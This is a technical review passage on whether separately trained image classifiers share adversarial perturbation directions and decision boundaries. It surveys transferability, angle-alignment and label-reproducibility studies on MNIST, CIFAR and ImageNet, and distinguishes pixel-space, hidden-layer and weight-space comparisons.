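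In one study, 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines were each trained on 10,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits. Perturbations transferred well among the neural networks and among the linear classifiers. Perturbations from neural networks also had some effect on the linear classifiers, but those from linear classifiers fooled the neural networks only slightly more often than random noise did. The neural networks must therefore share something beyond the directions a linear classifier uses.

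Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, shifting inputs along the difference between the class means fools many kinds of classifier. But they built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers, even though both are accurate and vulnerable to attack.

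### Comparing the directions themselves

In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) measured the angle between two networks' adversarial directions at the same image while both were training. The networks had different starting weights and were trained on the same images in different orders. BenShmuel replaced each angle above 90 degrees with 180 degrees minus that angle, so that opposite directions counted as the same, and averaged the results over about 100 test images.

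For two fully connected networks trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, the average angle began near 90 degrees and fell below 40 after a single training step, when both networks were still at chance accuracy (50%). The effect also appeared in convolutional networks and in a VGG-11 trained on two ImageNet classes.

BenShmuel traced this to the weights in the first layer. After one training step, the angles between updates to different units were 73 to 76 degrees, both within a network and between networks, compared with about 89 degrees for random vectors. Each update is a weighted sum of training images, so a likely reason is that photographs have a common component, such as their average brightness. The Adam optimiser strengthens the effect because its first step changes almost every weight by the full learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, that change is about as large as a typical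 starting weight in a layer with 3,072 inputs.

Later in training, the alignment also depended on the training settings. BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks on aeroplanes and cars until they converged, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. The test accuracies were about the same, but the angles between the two networks' perturbations differed greatly. The agreement between two networks' directions therefore depends on more than the data and architecture, so comparisons between architectures should use similar training settings or vary them deliberately.

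These experiments had only two classes. The normals of a two-class linear classifier all lie on one line, so a small angle between networks is easier to get than with 1,000 classes. Treating opposite directions as the same makes sense when comparing subspaces, but a perturbation that points the wrong way does not transfer.

Bell compared the subspaces of two networks with different starting weights, using a decomposition that attributes a prediction to the training images. For one test image, the decomposition calculates how the prediction would respond to changes in each training image's pixels. On MNIST, this gives a 60,000-by-784 matrix whose singular vectors show which pixel patterns matter most. About 94 of these vectors account for 95% of the variation around an MNIST test image, compared with 1,064 for CIFAR-10.

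Many of these components were similar in the two networks, but not identical. Bell showed the comparison for two networks and two test images. The gradients are taken with respect to the training images, not the test image, so they are not normals to the decision boundary. Some overlap is also expected on MNIST because many pixels are blank in every digit, which leaves fewer patterns available to the two networks.

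None of these studies reports principal angles between the shared normal subspaces of two separately trained networks. Liu and colleagues and BenShmuel compared directions one image at a time, and Bell compared a different kind of gradient. Their results suggest that separately trained networks have related directions, but do not show how much of one network's shared subspace recurs in another.

### How often two networks assign the same label

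Agreement on labels is easier to measure. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, took planes through three CIFAR-10 training images, sampled 2,500 points in each plane, and recorded how often two networks gave a point the same label. They averaged this reproducibility score over 500 planes and several training runs. The table shows the scores for different optimisers, along with the accuracy under stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

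| Architecture | Score, Adam | Score, SGD | Score, SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

The convolutional networks had similar decision regions, while the vision transformer, a fully connected network and MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches without convolution or attention, differed from them and from each other. Wider convolutional networks were more reproducible. Some of the difference between architectures may reflect accuracy, since networks that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree.

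Reproducibility was poor in networks just large enough to fit their training data. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, a narrow ResNet-18 of this size split the planes into many small regions that changed from run to run. Much wider networks fitted the same wrong labels with smoother, more repeatable regions. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised the reproducibility score in every architecture, by 0.1 to 3.5 points compared with plain SGD. This is consistent with Crawford and colleagues' finding that the method removes many perturbations specific to one network.

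However, a plane through three photographs is poorly suited to finding the shared normal subspace. On LeNet, only about 1% of the squared length of the difference between two images lay in the 200 shared curved directions, less than for a random vector. The planes that Somepalli and colleagues studied may therefore be almost perpendicular to the directions that attacks use. Two networks could agree across such a plane even if their minimal perturbations were unrelated.

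In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and training method. They measured how often two runs disagreed on 100,000 artificial images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, and did the same for CIFAR-100. Two runs disagreed less often for WideResNet-28 than for ResNet-18 or VGG-16, and more often after adversarial training. Disagreement fell as training went on and as the training set grew.

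Two networks can predict the same label almost everywhere even when the normals to their decision boundaries point in different directions. In the linear example of boundary tilting, turning the normal by 72 degrees, towards a direction in which the data hardly vary, changed only 0.2% of predicted labels. Lei and colleagues would find almost no difference between two runs that ended at these two orientations, but the cosine between the runs' normals would be only 0.31. Conversely, adversarial training could make two networks disagree more often on labels while turning their normals towards the same image features.

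### Hidden layers and weights are not pixel directions

Networks trained on the same images share the same pixel coordinates, but each has its own hidden coordinates. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show why this matters for transfer in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second applies an invertible matrix to its hidden layer and undoes it in the next layer. Any perturbation of the pixels affects both networks equally, but a perturbation added to the hidden layer generally does not, because the same vector represents a different change in each network.

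If the matrix is a random rotation of H dimensions, the best hidden perturbation for the first network has on average about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second network as on the first, and it is as likely to help as to harm. For H = 512, the ratio is about 3.5%.

One experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. A universal perturbation of the pixels, aimed at a chosen class, worked nearly as well on new networks as on those used to compute it. Perturbations added to hidden layers mostly failed to transfer, though those at the first layer occasionally did. The pixel perturbations were large, with a smallest limit of 0.25 per value, which is a quarter of the full range if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. A perturbation that large can cross the boundaries of many networks even at shallow angles, so its success is not strong evidence that the networks'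 minimal perturbations share directions.

Researchers can compare normal subspaces directly in pixel space, but not in hidden layers. For example, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* identified weak directions inside three large models, but these directions have no common coordinates. To compare them, researchers would have to align the models' hidden layers first or trace the directions back to the pixels.

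According to a 2025 hypothesis, the weights of separately trained networks lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. This subspace is in the space of all possible weights, where each network is a single point, so its existence would not by itself imply that the networks share directions in the space of images.

For example, let B_1 and B_2 be two first-layer weight matrices, where B_1 uses only pixels in the top half of the image and B_2 only those in the bottom half. The matrices c_1B_1 + c_2B_2 form a two-dimensional weight subspace that contains both. But a network with first-layer weights B_1 has all its boundary normals in the top half of the image, and a network with B_2 has all of them in the bottom half, so every normal of the first network is perpendicular to every normal of the second.

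Networks with the same boundary normals can also have different weights. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its position in weight space but not its function, so every boundary normal stays the same. The weight-space and input-space subspaces coincide only in special cases, such as the two-class linear classifier, whose weight vector is also the normal to its boundary.
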